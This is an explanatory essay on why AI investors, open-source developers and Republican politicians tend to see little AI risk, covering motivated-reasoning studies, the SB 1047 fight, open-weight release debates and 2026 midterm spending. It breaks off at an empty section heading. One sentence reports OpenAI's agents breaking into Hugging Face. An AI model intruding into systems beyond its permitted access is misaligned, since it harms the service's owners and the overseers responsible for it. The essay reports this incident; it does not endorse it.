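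The effect was only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. The debaters' answers averaged a little over 50%, and the same change in odds would move someone's p(doom) from 10% to about 8%, which is too small a shift to turn a pessimist into a techno-optimist. The effect may be larger for founders, because a founder may argue for the same company for ten years, while debaters get a new motion and often a new side every few hours.

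The debaters also owned nothing that would rise in value if their side was right. Schwardmann and colleagues cite two studies of people whose position was closer to that of a shareholder. In a laboratory game by Chen and Gesche, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it themselves. Di Tella and colleagues studied squatters in Argentina, some of whom received legal title to their land for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The new owners came to view free markets more favourably than their neighbours without title did, though they may also have learned something true about markets from owning land.

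Researchers could test directly whether a financial stake in AI changes what people believe about its risks. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to trade, and these voters moved towards parties that favoured the peace process. The same design would work with shares in AI companies. If the new shareholders' p(doom) fell compared with that of people who weren't given shares, the reason couldn't be that less worried people choose to invest in AI.

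### Saying it without believing it

People with something to sell may simply keep quiet about its faults. Their published writing can't show whether they do, but it shows how much they differ. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by seven AI executives and investors: Andreessen, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

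Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that showed too much trust in technology, for example by promising a utopia or dismissing concerns, and sentences that did the opposite. Each text's score was the difference between the two counts, adjusted for length and with some kinds of sentence counting double. Andreessen's two essays were extremely one-sided, and his manifesto was the only text that acknowledged no concerns. A 2023 speech by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy was at the other extreme. All seven people had a large stake in AI, so having a stake doesn't determine what people say about it.

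Five of the seven became more techno-optimistic between their two texts. Pichai, for example, called for regulation in 2020 but stressed in 2025 that policy shouldn't hold back innovation. Pérez-Urbina warns that such shifts may reflect a different audience rather than new beliefs. Amodei, for instance, gave his first text at a summit on AI safety and wrote his second about AI's potential benefits.

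The score also doesn't reliably measure how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A writer who proposes a technical solution to a danger scores as more techno-optimistic, so a safety researcher who wanted better tools for monitoring AI could look like an enthusiast. Pérez-Urbina also studied only people with a stake, so the results can't show whether having a stake makes any difference.

### Private group chats

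What investors say to one another in private would reveal more. For *The group chats that changed America*, Smith (2025) spoke to about 20 members of a network of WhatsApp and Signal chats that revolved around Andreessen. In spring 2020, Sriram Krishnan, who later became a partner at a16z and then a White House adviser on AI, started a group for about a dozen of Silicon Valley's elite. Within a year he had launched dozens more, including some about AI. Members could set their messages to disappear, so there are few records of what they said.

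The writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, who was once in a group with Andreessen, told Smith that an outsider would "think everyone was arriving at conclusions independently" when a few people were talking to one another. Richard Hanania, a conservative writer, set up a chat of "smart right-wing people" at Andreessen's request in 2022 and came to see it as a "vehicle for groupthink". He left the following year after arguing with other members about Trump's claims of election fraud. A friend of Andreessen's said Hanania was the one whose politics had changed.

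Members of the chats disagreed, sometimes fiercely. In a 300-member group called Chatham House, the investor Joe Lonsdale accused Balaji Srinivasan, a former Coinbase executive, of having caught a "crazy China mind virus". When Smith asked about the argument, both men quickly posted on X that they were friends, and Lonsdale added that they would always be on the same side against "communists and lefty journalists". Smith had the impression that members now mostly keep honest disagreement inside the chats. If they do the same with disagreements about AI, investors may hold a wider range of opinions than they express publicly.

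People also left the chats over political disagreements, and after enough departures the remaining members will agree even if none of them has changed their mind. An earlier group that mixed liberals with technologists broke up in 2021, after some of the liberals publicly opposed laws against teaching critical race theory. In April 2025 David Sacks declared Chatham House "worthless" because its loudest members were too hostile to Trump, and asked for a new group "with just smart people". Three other prominent members soon left.

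Smith's sources mostly described conversations about politics rather than AI risk. The chats show that many influential investors talk to one another constantly, but we don't know whether any of them came to believe AI is safer as a result.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the founders it funds

Andreessen's firm has an unusually large stake in the outcome. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion* (2026) reported on its latest fundraising in January. According to *The Power Brokers*, an article in the firm's own newsletter, it has invested in 10 of the 15 most valuable private companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Databricks, and its portfolio companies account for 44% of the total value of AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. The firm owns only part of each company, so its share of that value is much smaller.

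In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and Horowitz presented the politics of their firm, a16z, as a defence of start-ups, or "Little Tech", against large companies and the government. They called bad government policies the greatest threat to start-ups and said the firm's political work, including its spending on elections, was entirely devoted to defending start-ups. Perault and McCune (2025) applied this programme to AI in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, arguing that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. In its recommendations for the national AI action plan, a16z objected to rules based on "speculative fear" and pointed out that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff.

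Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that Andreessen Horowitz opposes consumer protection because it would hurt the firm's investments. Whatever its motives, the firm is right that paperwork is harder for a company of five people than for Google. But it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which are not small companies. A law that covered only the largest developers would spare start-ups, so the firm's position on such laws is a good test of whether it is defending start-ups.

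Founders have reasons to care what firms like this think. Venture capitalists usually fund a start-up over several rounds, often invest alongside one another, and swap opinions about founders. In 2007 Yael Hochberg, Alexander Ljungqvist and Yang Lu found that American start-ups were more likely to survive to another funding round if their investors were well connected. Pérez-Urbina found that four of the ten largest venture firms had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic: a16z, Sequoia, General Catalyst and Khosla Ventures. A founder who called for strict limits on AI might worry about putting off several potential investors at once.

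The worry that founders must play down AI risk to attract investors may be exaggerated. Investors have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, whose leaders often talk about catastrophe. Frightening predictions evidently don't scare investors away from a fast-growing company, though a founder with no revenue may feel less free to make them.

As with the e/acc label, researchers could compare founders' posts about AI risk from before and after they first took venture capital, using founders who funded their own companies as the comparison group.

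### The talk show that OpenAI bought

Investors and founders also share their own media. The Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday, began as a podcast in October 2024. Its hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, come from start-ups rather than journalism, and they bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) calls techno-optimism the show's "defining trait". The show had only 74,000 YouTube subscribers and about 345,000 X followers, but its audience included many founders, executives and wealthy investors.

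OpenAI bought the show in April 2026 for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In the announcement, *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, Simo (2026) promised that the hosts would keep choosing their guests and making their own editorial decisions. But they would also report to Chris Lehane in OpenAI's strategy department and help with the company's communications. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told Michigan Public that OpenAI was "trying to control the conversation within the industry".

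The show was already optimistic before the purchase, so the purchase can't explain its optimism. Altman called it his favourite technology show and had known Coogan since investing in his first company more than a decade earlier. The purchase could still affect which criticisms the hosts are willing to make. O'Mara thought it might also backfire, since viewers may take the show less seriously if it looks like publicity for OpenAI.

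TBPN's viewers also hear from pessimists. The show streams on X, which Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes as the place where people in AI break and debate the industry's news. Jacob Coxon's resignation post there received more than 100 million views. An investor who learns about AI only from X will see many warnings, though perhaps with friends joking about them.

### How much is an investor's word worth?

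Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain examines it and says it is safe. Experts like her say this about 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, she would say this about 810 of the 900 safe ones and 30 of the 100 dangerous ones. So 30 of the 840 systems she calls safe are dangerous, and your estimate should fall to about 3.6%.

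Now suppose an investor says the same thing, and investors like him say it about 95% of safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones. They would say it about 855 of the safe systems and 90 of the dangerous ones. Your estimate should fall only to 9.5%, because he would probably have said so even if the system were dangerous.

This calculation depends only on how often the investor says "safe" when the system isn't, not on whether he was always an optimist, talked himself into it or is hiding his doubts. But the reason he says it does affect how to get more informative answers from him. Asking him in private would help if he is hiding doubts, but if he has talked himself into optimism, asking him to list the weaknesses in his own case might work better, as it did for Babcock's students.

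Ten such investors would together lower your estimate to about 6%, but only if each had examined the system separately.

The same calculation applies to people who are paid to warn about AI, including those who depend on grants for work on AI risk. If a campaigner calls 95% of dangerous systems dangerous, but also 90% of safe ones, her warning should raise your estimate that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 10.5%. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. The calculation also applies only when you are relying on someone's word. If the investor or the campaigner publishes a test that other people can repeat, the result counts as much as anyone else's.

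### Executives who warn about AI

Some people with large stakes in AI say it is very dangerous, including the lab heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the chance of human annihilation at about 20%. Of the 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's original list, only Musk signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

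A warning against one's own interests can be strong evidence if the person giving it rarely raises false alarms. The investor in the example calls 10% of dangerous systems dangerous but also 5% of safe ones, so his warning should raise your estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 18%. If he called only 1% of safe systems dangerous, his warning should raise it to 53%.

These warnings may not go against the executives' interests. They make the product sound powerful, may attract researchers who care about safety, and could lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as Andreessen suspects. Motivated reasoning can also lead an executive who accepts that AI is dangerous to conclude that his own company should build it first because it will be careful. So a stake in AI might affect people's views about who should build it more than their views about the danger.

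The risk of losing money probably makes investors careful about ordinary failures, such as a product that nobody wants or an accident that leads to lawsuits. It does much less to make them careful about a catastrophe. If AI killed everyone, an investor who had dismissed the danger would be no worse off than one who had warned about it, and would probably have made more money until then.

Investors could also want faster development even if they judge the risk correctly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that someone acting for all of humanity would spend heavily to prevent an AI catastrophe, even an unlikely one. An investor shares in the profits from faster development, while nearly all the people who would die in a catastrophe own no part of the company. An investor could therefore agree with a pessimist that the risk is 5% and still oppose paying to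 reduce it.

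## Why do open-source AI developers tend to see little risk in releasing models?

Many open-source developers own no part of an AI company, so an investor's motives can't explain their views. They also worry more about risk than their reputation suggests. Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 users of its question-and-answer site for programmers. Of these, 44% thought open-source AI was a security risk and 48% did not, yet 86% said it served the public's best interest. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% thought it was a security risk but still in the public's best interest. But a "security risk" could mean anything from a software bug to a bioweapon, and most respondents were probably users of open-source software rather than people who release AI models.

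A 2024 blog post, *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, covers people with firmer opinions. Its author, who opposes restrictions, used AI models to analyse the 332 comments about open models that companies, academics and others had sent the US government. By that estimate, about 80% were favourable. The author thought the true figure was closer to 70% but didn't check by hand. Almost all the commenters admitted that open models carry risks.

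Most supporters therefore seem to think the risks are worth taking, not necessarily that they are small. Some developers do claim that the risks are small. Google's paper on its open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), predicted that releasing them would have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed.

### The case for releasing models

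*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that outsiders can study an open model much more closely than a closed one. Researchers can look inside an open model, run it without safety filters, and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Two of the paper's 25 authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, later wrote "AI as Normal Technology".

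Open release also spreads power, because anyone can change an open model, while the developer of a closed model decides what it will refuse to do for everyone who uses it. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Small firms also save the cost of training, which Kapoor and colleagues put at about $6 million for Meta's Llama 2.

They propose judging the danger by **marginal risk**, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first names a threat and who might carry it out, then asks how serious the threat would be without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make it worse, considers the prospects for new defences, and states any assumptions. For example, a model that only repeats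 what Wikipedia says about a virus adds almost no risk.

The test doesn't always favour release. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use AI too, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models for this. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models let unskilled people make them of a specific person on a laptop.

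They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They acknowledge that those six studies hadn't demonstrated extra risk but that it could still exist. They add that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves out AI takeover, so a pessimist who mainly fears that can't take reassurance from it.

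Several of the authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. But the idea has spread well beyond them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

One difficulty is that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose ten companies take turns releasing a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have made the best available model 63% more useful to attackers. Google could fairly say that Gemma 2 was weaker than existing open models, but the companies that released those models couldn't have used the same defence.

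### Why opponents want more caution

Both sides agree that nobody can recall an open model and that users can train its safeguards away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of someone training an open model on virology papers to help make a biological weapon. It calls it irresponsible to release a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and asks for a cost-benefit analysis instead of an "ideological commitment" to openness. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues reached a similar view earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), they thought open source had done good so far but would probably soon bring an unacceptable level of risk.

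A company can switch off a closed model if it later finds a danger, but it can't recall the copies of an open model that people have downloaded. So even if the two are equally likely to be dangerous, the developer of the open one has more reason to test it before release.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the off switch matters less than it seems. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he points out that a company can cut off only its own customers, and argues that the attackers people fear were never customers. Most of the companies publishing the best open models are also beyond the US government's reach. But an attacker who can't find an equally good open model has to become a customer, steal the closed model or buy access from someone who has it. Krikorian's argument is therefore stronger for abilities that open models already have than for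 those that only closed models have.

OpenAI faced this question before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its release changed little, but only because other developers had already released models nearly as good as its closed one.

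### How open-source culture reinforces the belief

Programmers have an old principle, called "Freedom 0", that nobody should restrict how people use free code. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that the Open Source Initiative's influential definition of open-source AI keeps this rule. A model whose licence banned work on biological weapons would therefore not qualify. At a workshop on openness that Smith and colleagues held, participants disagreed about whether openness was a means or an end in itself. Someone who considers it an end may want to release a model even if the risk is high, and believing that the risk is low makes that more comfortable.

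In a 2022 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes. Many appealed to Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, or said that the technology was neutral or would arrive anyway. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) adds that the community knew about the ethical problems but thought strict rules might lead people to copy the project and continue elsewhere. This worry is reasonable, but it also gives contributors an excuse to set no rules.

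Developers also gain status by releasing models. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that programmers write free code partly to impress their peers and future employers. A popular AI model can impress the same people, but few people hear about a model that its developer decided not to publish. This gives developers a reason to release models, and it also means that researchers who often hold them back are unlikely to become leading figures in open-source AI.

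Developers' daily experience can make release look safer than it is. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of open models can't normally see how people use them. They hear from users who report bugs or thank them, but not from scam victims, who don't know which model wrote the email. Developers also write little about risk. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) analysed 265 documents that discussed ethics, out of 2,346 accompanying open models, and found that most covered risks only briefly. Many of the models may have been too small to need more.

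Some firms also need open models for their business. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that American companies' use of Chinese open models would be good for Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). Companies that sell closed models have the opposite incentive. Krikorian cites a Mozilla estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only 4% of the revenue, so these companies could gain a lot from any rule that pushed customers towards closed models.

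### The fight over California's SB 1047

All of these motives played a part in the debate over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, and could have been liable if their carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

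Opponents of California's SB 1047 wrote many letters. Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but feared for the open-source community. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) later asked the governor to consider alternatives. Andreessen Horowitz's letter disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source ones. In a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren warned that companies would stop releasing models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee nobody could misuse their models.

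These claims varied in accuracy:

| Claim | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse their models. | This was exaggerated. The final bill asked for reasonable care, and earlier drafts didn't require certainty either. |
| Developers are liable for what others do with their models. | This was partly right. A careless developer could be liable for a catastrophe, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million altering the model. |
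| Developers must build in a kill switch. | This was misleading for open models. The duty covered only copies that the developer still controlled. |
| Large companies would become more dominant. | This was possible. Small companies didn't train models that expensive, but they would suffer if large companies stopped releasing theirs. |

The second claim was the best argument against the bill. Nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care for a model whose safeguards any user could remove, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against releasing it.

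Organisations mostly took the side that suited them. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that OpenAI had asked for federal action but had not criticised any particular provision. But Anthropic, which would have had to comply, concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk also backed it, although it could have applied to xAI.

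Employees didn't always share their employers' views. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it. The signatories were a small, self-selected group, so the letter doesn't show how common such disagreement was.

Two other cases help to separate the influence of money from that of culture. EleutherAI opposed the bill even though it had never trained a model anywhere near the threshold, so the law wouldn't have applied to its own work. It may have been defending a principle, or its supply of models from larger companies. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has strong ties to the culture of openness, having co-founded Creative Commons, which gives people free licences for sharing their work. Yet he signed a letter supporting the bill with Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist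 Stuart Russell.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Open-source developers wanted the veto, but his reasoning could justify regulating more of them.

### Chinese models and cheaper attacks

The Chinese company Moonshot revived the argument when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune reports that the model could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests while costing $15 per million output tokens (chunks of text) instead of $50. DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open model, cost 87 cents. After reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations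 had signed it by 3 August.

The letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail too. OpenAI's own agents had given an example of such a failure that month when they broke into Hugging Face. The signatories included Google and OpenAI, which keep most of their best models closed, so support for openness now extends far beyond open-source developers.

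Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A company can often fix a software flaw quickly, but he feared that AI might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, and that defending against it would take years.

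The Next Web reports that Anthropic had made its own marginal-risk argument a month earlier, when the US government restricted two of its models. The company objected that the ability in question was already widely available from other models. Open-source developers are not the only ones who find this argument more convincing when it is about their own models.

Evidence of misuse has also grown. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to closed models). But it said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the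 tools gave them no new capability.

Attackers can do more harm without gaining new abilities, so the last point doesn't prove that the marginal risk is low, though optimists could quote it as proof. An attack that earns a criminal $200 on average isn't worth attempting if it costs $1,000 to carry out, but it is worth repeating thousands of times if a free model cuts the cost to $20. The agency's report makes it hard to argue that criminals have no use for open models, which was a reasonable view in 2024. It doesn't show how many of the attacks depended on open models, because some attackers used closed ones.

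Researchers are also trying to make open models safer. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at EleutherAI, removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data instead of training the finished model to refuse questions. Later training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not restore the knowledge, though the model could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The model was also small, and a more capable one might infer what the filter had removed.

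Few developers measure marginal risk even now. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much more risk open models will pose than closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives. Developers who say their model adds little risk are therefore often making a claim that nobody has tested.

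### Have the advocates changed their minds?

The leading advocates' public position has hardly changed. In 2024 Mozilla called open source one of the clearest ways to reduce the risks of AI, and in 2026 it signed a letter that said much the same. The letter admits some risk, but most supporters had already done so two years earlier. Neither text gives a probability, so the people behind them could have become more worried without changing their public statements. The letter also appeared two months before the rise in attacks began, so it can't show how its signatories responded to that rise.

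Companies' release decisions may be more informative than the statements they sign. Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. By then, Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with its rivals and had commercial reasons to keep its best work to itself.

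## Has AI optimism become a Republican position in the United States?

Republican leaders have mostly sided with the optimists since 2024, and several of the biggest donors on AI have supported them. But most Republican voters think AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, and some of the party's best-known politicians agree.

### Why investors backed Trump

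On 16 July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast. Both had supported Democrats, and Andreessen had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016. They said Trump would be better for start-ups and gave three main reasons. Regulators under President Biden had sued crypto companies, an industry for which their firm had raised billions. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. Biden had also proposed a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, which would count gains on shares they hadn't sold. Andreessen called the tax the final straw, because founders could owe money on shares that nobody was ready to buy.

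Someone who cared only about crypto or taxes could also have endorsed Trump. He had also taken the investors' side on AI before they endorsed him. He promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise eight days before the endorsement. The alignment looks more like sorting than conformity, because Andreessen and Horowitz didn't need to persuade Trump or change their own minds about AI to agree with him.

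Horowitz also told his staff in October 2024 that he and his wife would donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a friend of theirs.

### What the administration did

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February, Vice President J. D. Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned, as Andreessen had in his essay about Baptists and bootleggers, that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more open-weight models, but also for government testing of leading models for national security risks.

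Accelerationists also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, the Republican Marsha Blackburn negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and others voted with the majority once they knew they had lost. But Republicans controlled the Senate and still couldn't agree to keep the moratorium, which 17 Republican governors had opposed in a letter.

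Supporters tried again with that year's defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is slower and less certain than a ban. According to Leicht's *Failing the Future*, neither the accelerationists nor their opponents had won by April 2026, as there was no moratorium and no substantive regulation. Leicht, who wants a more moderate accelerationism, thought this a poor result for people whose allies controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and expected others to write the eventual rules because accelerationists had spent their time arguing against having any.

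### Republicans who want AI restrained

Opponents of the moratorium included Senator Josh Hawley, Florida's governor Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill, then said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no. In September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a law requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing.

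These Republicans want limits on AI because they worry about jobs and children, distrust large technology companies, defend states' right to make their own laws, and in some cases object on religious grounds to machines that replace people. Most of these reasons don't depend on a high p(doom).

Vance has tried to satisfy both the techno-optimists and the populists. At a conference that Andreessen's firm hosted in March 2025, he called himself a proud member of both tribes and argued that new technology would make workers better off.

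In July 2026, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that effective accelerationists had brought their disappointment on themselves. "Decel president" is an exaggeration, since Trump's administration was still fighting state AI laws, but the label had some basis. The administration restricted two of Anthropic's models that summer, and officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, which many American start-ups use.

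Trump's statements about AI then shifted back and forth between September and November. On 14 September, in the week that his officials attacked effective altruism, he called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax", as Scribner reports. On 4 October he announced a government AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had stopped dismissing the danger but hadn't accepted the policies that pessimists want, so Republicans who wanted to follow him would have struggled to tell what his position was.

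### Money in the midterms

Much of the industry's political money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest for AI is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April 2026 the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

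Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The two networks disagree less than their fights suggest. Both accept some rules, including protections for children, and they mainly disagree over whether national rules should override state ones.

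Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic one. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation but support candidates from both parties. In Texas, it had spent money only on Republicans by mid-March 2026 (The Texas Tribune, 2026), but in May it endorsed three Democrats in other states, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Companies need allies in Congress whichever party wins, so the network's donors have good reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Some of them also support Trump. In 2025, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that backs him.

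The most expensive fight was among Democrats. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran in the June 2026 primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together, that was more than two-fifths of what the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without weakening support for AI safety there.

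Leicht had warned in April that this might happen. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily against a few politicians and made others afraid to oppose the industry. That strategy works only if everyone can see that the money decided the result. The attacks had instead brought Bores attention and donations, and if he lost, people would argue about why.

After June the networks became more cautious. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes crypto groups using the same tactic, giving small sums to candidates who will win anyway, which rewards loyal politicians and improves the groups' success rate.

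Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped them. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The candidate they spent the most to support in a competitive general election race was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Stan puts the AI money behind her at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

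The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI, spent over $1 million on Michigan's Republican Senate candidate and $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine. Both lost, as did the Republicans it supported in Iowa and Kansas. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI while warning that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Unlike Leading the Future, the group presented AI as a Republican cause.

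The losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money, because it was a bad year for Republicans whatever they thought about AI. In close races, most of the Republicans whom either AI camp supported lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, whom Public First had helped in his primary. Public First had at least one clear success, in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans and a Democrat unseated him. Even so, few Republicans will have concluded that supporting AI companies wins elections. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

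### Optimists outside the Republican Party

Some prominent techno-optimists are Democrats. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was an early funder of OpenAI, gave millions of dollars to Harris's campaign. A few months later he published *Superagency*, which argues for giving as many people as possible access to AI and fixing problems as they arise. The investor Vinod Khosla also supported Harris. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium that Blackburn and Hawley opposed, and California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

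Others want faster technology for socialist reasons. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani argued that automation could give everyone a life of plenty if the public owned it. The informal Twitter poll found about as many self-described e/accs on the left as on the right. Many open-source developers defend free access to code without tying it to either party, and much of the engineering work on AI requires no political opinion.

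Andreessen gets far more attention than any of these people, and his endorsement made it easy to assume that other optimists had moved with him, though nobody has measured how many did.

### What voters think

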